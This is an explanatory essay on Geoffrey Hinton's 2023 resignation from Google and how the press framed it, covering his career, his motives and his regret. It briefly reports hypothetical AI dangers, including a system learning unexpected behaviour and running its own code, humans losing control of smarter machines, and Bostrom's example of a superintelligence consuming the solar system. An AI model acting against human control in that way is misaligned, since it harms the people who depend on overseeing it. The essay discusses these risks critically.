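# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 departure from Google as a media event

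## Who was Geoffrey Hinton in spring 2023, and what was the public hearing about AI?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has spent most of his career on neural networks. These computer systems learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, and modern chatbots are based on them. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and that part of him regretted his life's work. Other newsrooms covered the story, and over the following months Hinton gave interviews in which he described AI as a possible threat to human survival.

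Hinton's departure was a media event in the loose sense that its importance lay largely in the coverage it set off. The technology itself did not change the day he left. Media scholars often use the term more narrowly. Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz, in their 1992 book on the subject, define a media event as a public ceremony that television shows live, such as a royal wedding or the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977. In *‘No More Peace!’*, Katz and Liebes (2007) write that such a ceremony interrupts everyday life and programming, follows a script, draws a huge audience that feels obliged to watch, and gets a reverent commentary. They contrast it with live coverage of disaster, terror and war. Hinton's resignation fits neither group, because it reached the public as a newspaper article and involved no ceremony or catastrophe to broadcast.

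### An unfashionable idea

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a person wrote. To make one recognise a cat in a photograph, a programmer would have to describe what a cat looks like, pixel by pixel, in every pose and every light. A neural network starts without such rules. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. The network takes in the photograph as a long list of numbers, the units multiply and add, and the network produces a guess. At first the weights are random and the guesses are worthless. After each guess, the computer measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. With enough examples, the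 network begins to give right answers about photographs it has never processed before.

The backward step is called backpropagation. Hinton helped develop it, according to *Neural Net Worth*, a profile of him and two colleagues in Communications of the ACM. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams wrote the 1986 paper that made the method popular, and Hinton has credited Rumelhart with the basic idea. Other researchers had proposed versions of the method in the 1970s.

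For most of Hinton's working life, his field considered neural networks a dead end. In 1958 The New York Times published a prediction that the Perceptron, an early neural network by the Cornell scientist Frank Rosenblatt, would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The machine could barely tell left from right, according to *Mr. Robot*, a profile of Hinton in the magazine Toronto Life (Onstad, 2018). A 1969 book on Perceptrons by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then gave most computer scientists the impression that such devices were nonsense. Hinton began his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. His adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time, and Hinton told Communications of the ACM that others thought he was "just completely crazy".

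He then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 1987 he moved to Toronto, partly because the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research and he did not want its money. Ilya Sutskever, who belonged to his Toronto group in the early 2000s, remembered about ten students who thought of themselves as outsiders. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, published in The New Yorker, that Hinton thought the work might come to fruition a century later, after his death.

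It took much less time than that, because computers became faster and the internet supplied vast amounts of pictures, recordings and text. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, entered a neural network in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to identify objects in photographs, and did far better than any competitor. That result won over researchers who had resisted decades of argument. Yann LeCun, who had worked in Hinton's laboratory and later directed AI research at Facebook, told Communications of the ACM that experiments had persuaded people after theorems had failed to. Companies soon used neural networks to transcribe speech and translate languages. From about 2018 Google, OpenAI and others began training them on huge amounts of digital text, which led to the chatbots.

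### A part-time post and a nickname

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded a three-person company, DNNresearch, in 2012, and Google bought it in March 2013. The University of Toronto's announcement, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), gave no price, but later reports put it at $44 million. The two students moved to Google, while Hinton, who was 65, arranged to divide his time between the company and the university and to spend several months a year at Google's headquarters in California. The deal allowed him and his students to publish "whenever and whatever we like", he said in *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity. That freedom concerned research, and Hinton later told Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter who broke the story of his departure, that he had not wanted to criticise Google or any other company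 publicly until he had quit.

By 2019 Hinton was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, and chief scientific adviser of the Vector Institute, an AI laboratory in the same city. Published descriptions of him mentioned different posts. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), a notice from a professional society of AI researchers, listed his two Toronto posts but not his Google one. In May 2023 Sara Brown, writing for MIT's business school, introduced him by both his university and Google titles, while Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* described the Google job he had given up as part-time.

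Media researchers call this sort of choice "framing", meaning that a writer stresses some parts of a story and so suggests what it is about and who is responsible. The headlines "Emeritus professor, 75, gives up part-time job" and "Godfather of AI quits Google over dangers" would both describe the same event accurately, but only the second would make a reader wonder what Google has been doing.

Besides the nickname, Hinton had formal recognition in the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. He shared it with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal for work that had made deep neural networks (networks with many layers) a critical part of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the prize, titled its press release "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution" (ACM, 2019). "The Godfather of AI" credits only one person, which is unfair to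 LeCun and Bengio, and to Rumelhart and the students as well.

Newspaper readers who had never heard of backpropagation could still gather from the nickname "godfather of AI" that Hinton had been there at the beginning, and that the people now building chatbots were in some sense his family. Onstad wrote in 2018 that dozens of Hinton's former students had risen to prominence in universities and at Facebook, Google, Apple and Uber. By 2023 his former student Sutskever was chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

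The nickname, and the life story that came with it, also invited a weaker inference, that Hinton was likely to be right about AI's dangers because he had once been right against nearly everyone. Profiles presented him as a heretic whom events had vindicated, but he had been right about whether neural networks would work, which is a separate question from whether they endanger humanity. Metz noted that many experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, called that threat hypothetical.

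### Five months of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The program could answer typed questions in fluent prose, summarise a novel or write computer code. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next word. More than a million people tried it within days. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that it had 100 million users within two months, the fastest growth of any app until then. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

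Early in 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot with the same technology to its search engine, Bing. Google, whose main business is search, announced a rival called Bard. In March, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, as Fast Company Middle East recalled in its report on Hinton. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

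The press was slower than the public to take up ChatGPT. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured online coverage with Media Cloud, a database of news stories, and television coverage with an archive of broadcasts, and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Journalists noticed the launch, but online coverage rose steeply only in January and February 2023, when the publisher BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put its chatbot into Bing, and Google announced Bard. Television coverage grew at roughly the same time, with stories nearly every day from early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, gave the chatbots more time than the cable news channels did. Among the cable news channels, CNN and Fox News ran more than MSNBC. Six months after the launch, ChatGPT had about as much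 airtime as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin was already more than a decade old, and much more coverage than virtual reality or deepfakes.

Companies therefore seem to have driven the coverage. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a programme in journalism ethics at Santa Clara University, told the Tow Center that coverage of the technology tends to follow what its makers say it will do. The counts and the business channel's lead fit this view but cannot prove it. ChatGPT was gaining most of its first 100 million users in those same weeks, so editors may have been responding to their audience as much as to press releases. A count of stories about one product will also inevitably include a good deal of product news, so it is a poor guide to how much newspapers were printing about AI's risks.

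The volume of coverage matters because news influences which issues people think are important, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. This is distinct from changing their opinions of those issues. If chatbots led the evening news for a month, for example, viewers might start naming AI when a pollster asked about the country's most important problems, even if no more of them opposed it than before.

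In April 2023, after roughly three months of almost daily television stories about AI, about half of the voters in a Fox News poll were still not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. Many of the people who came across Hinton's name in May had presumably heard a lot about chatbots but understood little of how they worked.

Several researchers thought the coverage was partly to blame. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Tow Center that coverage of new technologies follows a familiar cycle: people make large promises, reporters divide between apocalypse and utopia, and more sober work follows some months later. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society objected to headlines that attributed thoughts and wishes to software, such as one in The New York Times about Bing's chatbot wanting to be alive. She wanted more reporting on the small group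 of investors and builders who stood to make a great deal of money. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University described a "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. The Tow Center's article, published after Hinton's departure, included some of the follow-up coverage of his interview among the science-fiction versions of the AI story.

The disagreement was partly about the technology itself. Diakopoulos described a chatbot as a program that uses the statistics of existing text to add one more word. Hinton accepts that chatbots predict words but thinks they do more than that. He told Rothman that a system has to understand what a text is about to predict the next word really well, so training it to predict forces it to understand. If Hinton is right, a reporter can write that a chatbot "understands" a question without exaggerating. A story about machines that outthink people would also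 describe something at least possible, whereas on Diakopoulos's view it would be misleading.

The most extreme stories were about the end of humanity, a danger that philosophers called an existential risk long before ChatGPT. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines this as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The risk must be both global and terminal, meaning that no recovery follows. A worldwide recession doesn't qualify because people recover from it, and genocide doesn't because the rest of the species survives. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, excluded even a world war fought with conventional weapons, since humanity could eventually rebuild, though he added that such a disaster may still be horrible. The definition doesn't depend on likelihood, so an existential risk can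 be very improbable.

Bostrom's list of candidates already included AI. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. By his definition, neither a flood of fake photographs nor the loss of millions of office jobs is an existential risk, but a permanent loss of human control over AI could be. Newspaper readers in spring 2023 were likely to see all three grouped together as the dangers of AI.

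## What did The New York Times report on 1 May 2023, and how did it tell the story?

Hinton told Google in April 2023 that he was resigning. Metz (2023) broke the story on Monday 1 May in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, writing that Hinton had given notice "last month". Popular Science, in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, put the notice in March.

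Google was reorganising its AI research in the same weeks. On 20 April, it merged its Brain team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge (Alba and Love, 2023). Jeff Dean became chief scientist. VentureBeat suggested that Hinton's departure gave context to the merger, but the same report wrongly named Hinton as the leader of Brain and Dean as the head of the new unit. Metz does not mention the merger, and neither Hinton's remarks in the article nor Google's statement links it to the resignation.

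Metz interviewed Hinton in the last week of April, in the dining room of Hinton's house in Toronto. On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hinton would not tell Metz what he and Pichai had discussed, so he and Metz must have been in touch that day or later. Hinton had probably left Google by the time the article appeared. He dated his departure to the end of April in an oral-history interview at the University of Edinburgh (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), and a CNN report carried by the Boston television station WHDH said he confirmed on Monday 1 May that he had left the week before.

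Metz gave Google's side in two sentences from Dean, who said the company remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning about new risks "while also innovating boldly". VentureBeat printed a longer and much warmer version, in which Dean praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs", thanked him for a decade of work, and said he had enjoyed their conversations and would miss him. Dean also noted that Google was one of the first companies to publish principles for AI. Google may have sent the Times a shorter text, or someone at the paper may have cut it. Either way, Times readers saw a company defending its record, with no sign that Hinton and Dean were on good terms. Dean did not answer any of Hinton's specific warnings in either version.

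### The order of the dangers

The article has 27 short paragraphs, and Metz does not describe Hinton's specific fears until the twentieth. Before that, he covers the resignation, two open letters from other researchers, Google's response and Hinton's career. Metz does preview the dangers in the sixth paragraph, writing that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) can already spread misinformation, could soon threaten jobs, and might one day be a risk to humanity. He attributes the last to "tech's biggest worriers" and does not say there whether Hinton is one of them.

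Hinton's own list of dangers follows the same order, from the nearest to the most distant. His immediate concern is that false photos, videos and text will flood the internet, until the average person will "not be able to know what is true anymore". This could happen without further progress in AI or a machine with aims of its own, because people who want to deceive others now have an easy way to do it.

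Metz then turns to jobs, writing that chatbots mostly complement human workers for now but could replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do routine tasks. Hinton says the technology "takes away the drudge work" and might take away more than that. He does not predict how many jobs it might replace or how soon.

Metz turns to the threat to humanity as a whole only after this, and he covers it in two sentences. He writes that Hinton worries future systems will be a threat because they often learn unexpected behaviour from the vast amounts of data they analyse, and that this becomes a problem once people let them run computer code as well as write it. A chatbot that only writes a program can do little harm by itself, because a person still has to read the program and decide whether to run it. If the system can also run the program, nobody has to check it first, and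 any unexpected behaviour the system learned in training can directly affect files, accounts or other machines.

That explains how an AI system might do damage nobody intended, but it doesn't explain how the damage could threaten everyone. For that, a reader would also need a reason to think that people could not simply switch the system off. Hinton gave one in 2015, saying in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Nick Bostrom, that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The Times article doesn't include a similar argument, although Metz does quote Hinton as saying that companies should not scale up the technology further until they understand whether they can control it.

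The list ends with autonomous weapons, which get one sentence at the end of the same paragraph. They fit oddly with the worry about runaway code, which is that a system will do something its makers never wanted, whereas a government that builds a robot soldier wants it to kill. Metz had mentioned earlier that Hinton opposes the use of AI on the battlefield. Hinton was reluctant to take Pentagon money in the 1980s, so his fear of weapons was probably the oldest on the list, and it did not come from chatbots.

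The word "extinction" does not appear in the article. "Humanity" appears three times: in the preview, in a quotation from the pause letter, and in the paraphrase of Hinton's long-term worry. Metz quotes Hinton on fakes and on jobs but not on the threat to humanity. The quotation after the paraphrase is about when machines might become smarter than people, not about what they would do then.

Other writers emphasized the danger to humanity more than Metz did. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) turned his phrase "threat to humanity" into the possibility that AI could "get rid of humanity itself". Lazarus (2023) had better grounds for a similar emphasis in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, because he spoke to Hinton himself, ten minutes after the Times had published. He wrote in his second sentence that Hinton now believed AI could wipe out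 humanity. He also reported that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months.

Lazarus's order is closer to the emphasis Hinton later said he had intended. In June 2024, Hinton told Galanos that he had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. By then he had been giving interviews on the subject for a year, and he may have been reading his later emphasis back into the first interview. But if his memory is right, Metz left Hinton's main point until last and treated it most briefly.

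There is a simpler explanation for the order. On the same day, the Times ran Metz's explainer about the pause letter, *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?* (Metz, 2023), which covers disinformation, jobs and loss of control in the same sequence and in some of the same words. Both articles mention paralegals, personal assistants and translators. Both also include the worries about unexpected behaviour learned from vast amounts of data and about systems running their own code, but in the explainer Metz attributes these to people at the Future of Life Institute, not to Hinton. Presumably Metz was writing both pieces at once and reused his sentences. Hinton may well have agreed with every one of them, but the paraphrases are weak evidence of how he himself described the danger, and the direct quotations are more reliable.

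### From "groundbreaker to doomsayer"

In the fifth paragraph, Metz makes the resignation part of a larger story, writing that Hinton's "journey from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer" marks a remarkable moment for the industry at perhaps its most important turning point in decades. This judgement is Metz's own. The next day, ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI Reorganization* (2023) quoted the sentence as an example of the newspaper's habit of adding opinions to what an expert had told it. The complaint is a little unfair, since readers expect a reporter to explain why an event matters. But "doomsayer" is a strong word for Hinton, who does not predict doom in the article. He calls the trend "scary" and says it is hard to see how to stop bad actors.

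Hinton was already gloomy about AI in 2015, although the word "journey" suggests that he had once been untroubled. The New Yorker's writer met him that year at a conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton, by then a Google employee, was the keynote speaker. He told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, but said he did not expect it before 2070.

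The change Metz reports in Hinton's views is largely one of timing. Until 2022, Hinton thought that systems trained on text were inferior to the way people handle language. As Google and OpenAI trained much larger systems, he came to think that they were overtaking human intelligence in some respects, and that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better" than what went on in the brain. He told Metz that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and that he obviously no longer thought so.

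This is a large change in practice, because a danger that might arrive within twenty years can't be left to people who are still at school, as one arriving in 2070 could be. Yet Metz printed only the estimate that Hinton had given up, so Times readers learned that the date had moved closer but not how close it now was. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, recalled that Hinton had told CBS in March that general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away, where he had until recently expected 20 to 50. That earlier range doesn't quite match the one in the Times, perhaps because he was answering slightly different questions.

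### Regret, and the excuse beside it

The article's most repeated claim is also a paraphrase. In the third paragraph, Metz writes, "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." Metz attributes the regret to Hinton but doesn't quote him, so Hinton's exact words are unknown. In later interviews, Hinton described his regret in more qualified terms.

The next sentence quotes Hinton, who says he consoles himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have." This partly supports the sentence before it, since nobody needs consoling over work they are simply proud of, and by calling the argument an excuse, he concedes that it may not be good enough. But if the argument is right and another researcher would have done the same work, Hinton's choices made little difference to where AI ended up, and he has less to regret.

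The strength of the excuse depends on which part of his life's work Hinton meant. Another group would probably have matched the success of 2012 soon afterwards, but it is less likely that others would have done the work of the unfashionable decades before it. The story of the lone believer makes Hinton an impressive witness, but it also makes him seem harder to replace. However, backpropagation had other inventors too.

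Retellings of the story differed in how carefully they treated the phrase "a part of him". Smithsonian Magazine wrote that Hinton "partly regrets" his advance and attributed this to Metz. Four weeks later, the Times's own podcast, The Daily, kept some of the qualification in its title, *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023). Prakash's article in Fortune, published the same day as the Times story, dropped the qualification. Its headline gave the difficulty of stopping bad actors as the reason for Hinton's regret. In the Times, his remark about bad actors comes four paragraphs after the sentence about regret and is not presented as the reason for it. By joining the paraphrased regret to the quoted remark, Fortune gave Hinton a motive that Metz had not reported.

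### The Oppenheimer ending

When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge of the American atomic bomb project: if something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Metz ends the article with this answer and the sentence "He does not say that anymore."

The New Yorker's profile made the connection to Oppenheimer before Metz did. When Bostrom asked in 2015 why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but that in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The magazine's writer recognised the echo of Oppenheimer and included the original quotation. In 2023 Hinton gave Metz one of the usual arguments, or at least the "normal excuse", instead of the franker answer he had given Bostrom.

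The New Yorker also printed the rest of Oppenheimer's sentence, which the Times did not include. Oppenheimer went on to say that people argue about what to do with such a thing "only after you have had your technical success". The ending of the Times article reads differently with those words included, because Hinton's career had followed the full quotation rather closely, even if he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer. He had worked on neural networks for half a century, they had succeeded beyond his expectations, and he was now arguing about what to do with them.

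The physicist Joseph Rotblat fits the idea of renunciation better. The MIT Press Reader's *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”* describes him as leaving the bomb project once the original reason for building the weapon had gone. He left before the bomb was finished, whereas Hinton left a company that already had a chatbot on the market.

### What the article includes against its own drama

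Metz included material that complicates his story, though much of it comes late. In the nineteenth paragraph he reports Hinton's view that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release anything that might cause harm. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Google began racing to release the same kind of product. On this account, the problem is competition, which Hinton thinks may be impossible to stop, rather than any single company.

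The second paragraph gives a different impression. Metz writes that Hinton has "officially joined a growing chorus of critics" who say that the companies are racing toward danger with an aggressive campaign to create products. A reader who saw Google in the headline and stopped there would reasonably conclude that Hinton had left in protest at his employer, an implication he publicly disputed the same day. Prakash's version erred in Google's favour, reporting that Hinton had called the company a proper steward but omitting that he meant only until the year before.

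Near the end, Metz gives one sentence to the experts who call the threat hypothetical, and he neither names nor quotes any of them. The next sentence begins with "But" and returns to Hinton, who expects the race between companies to become a global one unless there is global regulation. Metz states the objection more strongly in that day's explainer, where he writes that many experts think the idea of AI destroying humanity is "wildly overblown". He quotes one of them, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. Etzioni calls existential risk hypothetical but disinformation a real problem that might need legislation.

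Calling the threat "hypothetical" is a milder objection than it may sound, because Hinton was himself talking about future versions of the technology and could accept the word and still be worried. He and his colleagues disagreed about how soon such systems might arrive and whether anyone needed to act beforehand, which was too much to explain in a single sentence. Hinton told Metz that regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can tell whether a company or country is working on AI in secret. His best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling it.

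### The missing probability

Metz gives no probability of catastrophe. The only numerical forecast in his article is the estimate of 30 to 50 years that Hinton had abandoned. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he was revising his timeline, and that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg is right about the timeline, but the odds are not in the interview.

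Hinton gave the range on other occasions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published a day before Lichtenberg's article, gives it as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction and does not link it to the Times. A hurried reader of a 2025 TechSpot article could easily think the range came from the 2023 interview. The article contains his "Look at how it was five years ago" line from that interview and, two paragraphs later, his remark that he agreed with Elon Musk on a chance of 10 to 20 percent.

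The mistake matters to Lichtenberg's argument. He was asking why Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, had caused so much more alarm than Hinton and others who had said much the same before him. If the 2023 story had led with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the two warnings would have looked alike. Metz's story was mostly about fake pictures and office jobs, with two sentences on the threat to humanity.

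## Why did Hinton leave, and did he regret his work?

On the day the Times article appeared, Hinton disputed part of it on Twitter. He wrote that Metz had implied he left Google so that he could criticise the company, when he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Republic World (2023), an Indian news site, printed the whole tweet. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, reported it as a denial that he had left to criticise his employer.

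Metz had not written that explicitly, but a reader could easily infer it from his sentence about a "growing chorus of critics". A commentator for the IET, a British engineering institution, noted that many people had assumed Hinton was criticizing Google. The commentator added that his case was unlike those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers whose departures from Google had been bitter public disputes.

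In his correction, Hinton denied only that he had left to attack Google. He still said that he had left so he could speak. He did not mention his age or any plan to retire, which he later called the main reason.

### Was he a whistleblower?

On 4 May, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had resigned a high-profile job "specifically to share his concerns" that unchecked AI development could endanger humanity. This came close to describing him as a whistleblower, an insider who reveals wrongdoing by an employer. Even in Fortune's account, though, he was warning about a technology. He released no documents and alleged no misconduct at Google.

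The view that Hinton left in protest still has some merit. He had told Metz that Google was a "proper steward" until the previous year, but he left that time limit out of his tweet. If he thought the race between Google and Microsoft was dangerous and perhaps impossible to stop, he must have had some objection to what Google was doing in the spring of 2023, however politely he put it.

He seems to have directed that objection at the competition. In June 2025 he discussed his departure with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, and The Singju Post published a transcript. Hinton said that he had not been "cross with anything Google was doing". He said Google had built chatbots early and held them back, possibly because it had a very good reputation to protect, while OpenAI had no reputation and could take the risk. This explanation of Google's caution is less flattering than "acted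 very responsibly", since a company that is careful for the sake of its reputation may stop being careful when a rival starts taking its customers. But Hinton was describing incentives, and he did so two years after leaving, when he had little reason to protect Google.

### A conflict of interest

In the week he left, Hinton mostly cited a conflict of interest. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss AI safety without having to worry about Google's business, and that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quoted the remark on 3 May, along with his comment that he also wanted to say many good things about Google, which people would find more credible once he no longer worked there.

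The second remark is hard to reconcile with whistleblowing, but it makes sense if Hinton thought that a salary from Google compromised anything he said about the company, including praise. The IET commentator similarly thought that Hinton would have to combine technical judgements with political, economic and moral ones, and that he seemed to consider this inappropriate, even irresponsible, for a senior Google employee.

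Demis Hassabis, who had just taken charge of Google's merged AI unit, reportedly said that Hinton could have raised his concerns and stayed. Hinton has since conceded this, telling Bartlett that he could have talked about AI safety while at Google and that the company had encouraged him to stay, work on the subject and do whatever he liked. But "you kind of censor yourself", he said, because it feels wrong to damage the company you work for, even if you could get away with it.

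So Google did not stop him from speaking, and the phrase "free to speak", which appeared in many reports, can mislead. Hinton had already discussed some of this in public while he was an employee, for instance in his CBS interview of March 2023.

Permission to speak would not have removed Hinton's conflict of interest, though. If Hinton had told Metz while still a Google vice president that companies should stop scaling up the technology for now, reporters would have asked whether Google agreed and whether it would withdraw Bard. Rivals could have suggested that Google wanted a pause because it was behind. Hassabis addressed whether Google would have tolerated the warning, but not how Hinton would have felt about giving it or how others would have interpreted it.

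### Retirement, with a chosen date

In later interviews, Hinton gave a more ordinary reason for leaving. He told Galanos in June 2024 that he had left "because I was old", and that he had used the opportunity to warn about AI. A year later he told Bartlett that the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, though he said he had done a very bad job of retiring. He was finding it harder to program and was making many more mistakes, which annoyed him. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he said he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway.

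Hinton told Bartlett that he joined Google to provide for his son, who has learning difficulties. He needed several million dollars to be sure his son would never end up on the street. An academic salary would not provide that, and an online course he taught made no money, so he concluded that he would have to sell himself to a big company. He was 65 when he joined, and he stayed almost exactly ten years. When Bartlett asked what he would tell his children to do if AI took people's jobs, Hinton replied that they had enough money because he had worked for Google for ten years.

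Hinton probably didn't invent the retirement explanation later, since it was already being reported in May 2023. Google told reporters that he had retired after ten years overseeing its research team in Toronto, according to The Christian Science Monitor. TechPowerUp, in a summary of his interviews that week, reported him as saying that at 75 it was time to retire. Neither report is strong evidence, since companies often describe departures as retirements out of courtesy and TechPowerUp was working at second hand. Hinton's tweet gave speaking about AI as his reason for leaving, while in the 2025 interviews it explained only the date. The tweet may have left out his retirement because it was short and answered a specific claim about Google.

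Hinton has given two accounts of how he chose when to leave. He told Bartlett that he wanted to talk freely at EmTech Digital, a conference organised by MIT Technology Review, where Brown heard him speak two days after the Times article. He told Zhao that he had timed his departure so he could speak freely to someone from The New York Times on 1 May. The accounts are compatible, because leaving at the end of April would have served both purposes. The date he gave Zhao is slightly wrong, apparently because he misremembered a busy week. Metz interviewed him in the last week of April, and the article was published on 1 May.

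Hinton left when he did because of his fears, not because he had turned 75 the previous December. He told Bartlett about "a eureka month or two" that convinced him machines would become much smarter than people. ChatGPT had appeared, and he had already seen similar systems inside Google. One of them, PaLM, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. He was also working on ways to run language models on hardware that used less energy, and this made him realise how much better digital systems are at sharing what they learn. Identical copies of a digital network can exchange the changes in their connections directly, whereas a person has to put knowledge into sentences, and the listener picks up only part of it.

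Hinton therefore became alarmed about AI at about the age when he had planned to retire, which makes his motives hard to separate, possibly even for him. Most plausibly, he would have left Google around then anyway, and his worry determined which week he left and made him want to tell a reporter about it. Nobody can know whether he would have quit over the same worry at 55, with a son still to provide for.

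### Two kinds of regret

Metz paraphrased Hinton as saying that a part of him regretted his life's work, but did not specify what kind of regret he meant. A journalist asked Hinton about this on 8 October 2024, the day he and the Princeton physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024) reports that Hinton distinguished guilt over doing something you knew you shouldn't have done from regret over a choice you would make again in the same position, although it "may in the end not turn out well". He said he had only the second kind of regret.

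Hinton's position is similar to that of a doctor who prescribes a drug on good evidence and learns years later that it may cause heart disease. The doctor can be very sorry and start warning patients without having done anything wrong. Hinton's second kind of regret is also unusual because the bad outcome has not happened yet and perhaps never will. Much of what he calls regret here could equally be called worry.

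News outlets struggled with Hinton's distinction between two kinds of regret. The Jordan Times reported that he was "still talking of regret rather than success", then quoted him as saying, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." Physics World reported that he admitted to some regrets and printed his explanation of the two kinds. When Hinton repeated the distinction in December, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), from the Canadian news site CKPG Today, opened by saying that he didn't regret the work. His position had not changed since October, but it could support either headline. Scienceline wrote that he had told the Times he regretted "some aspects of his life's work", whereas Metz's article said that part of him regretted all of it.

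In December, Hinton said something new, that he wished he had thought about safety earlier and that his research might have been unfortunate because superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) was coming faster than he had expected. This is the nearest he has come to blaming himself, though for neglecting safety rather than for building neural networks. He returned to the subject with Bartlett, saying that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks" and that other people had recognised 20 years earlier that machines might become smarter than humans. His excuse was that neural networks at that time were so much worse than people at vision and language that the worry seemed silly.

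That is a fair defence of his work in the 1980s and 1990s, but a weaker one of his years at Google. When he talked to Bostrom in 2015, two years into the job, he was already pessimistic about how political systems would use AI, and he carried on because discovery was "too sweet". He expected the danger to be decades away, and he may have thought that the benefits in medicine and elsewhere would outweigh it. But he can't say that the danger had not occurred to him by then. Any case for guilty regret rests on those years, and he has not addressed it in his answers about regret.

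Later in the Bartlett interview, Hinton had a chance to express regret about AI when Bartlett asked whether he should have approached anything in his career differently. Hinton answered that he had been obsessed with work and wished he had spent more time with his wife, who had died of cancer, and with his children when they were little. A moment earlier, he had used his faith in neural networks as an example when advising listeners not to abandon an intuition just because people call it silly. One answer in a long conversation doesn't prove much, but that advice would be odd coming from someone who felt guilty about where his intuition had led.

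### "A week or two"

In December 2025, Zhao asked Hinton directly whether he regretted his work. By Zhao's account, Hinton again said he felt no guilty regret. When he started, he had believed AI would mostly do good, in health care and education for example, and he said he would make the same choices again with the knowledge he had then. He was troubled that AI was advancing so fast that people might not have time to learn how to live with superintelligence.

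He then expanded on the "normal excuse" he had given Metz, saying he didn't feel "that guilty" because AI was the work of many researchers. Science might have waited decades without Newton or Einstein, he argued, but without him "things might have been delayed a week or two."

He needs only one of these defences. If he couldn't have known better, he did nothing wrong even if his work made a great difference. The claim that it made almost no difference is much less convincing, at least if that means a fortnight. Hinton told Bartlett that the best young students who believed in neural networks came to him because hardly any good universities had groups working on them. If that is right, the field without him would have lacked one of its few training grounds for decades. Other researchers would very likely have made the same advances anyway, since faster computers and more data were coming,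 but a delay of one or several years seems more plausible than a fortnight.

Hinton may have chosen the figure partly out of modesty, because he was also complaining that the media credit one person for collective work. The complaint is reasonable, but it also reduces his share of the blame.

### Sadness, and a doubt about the whole enterprise

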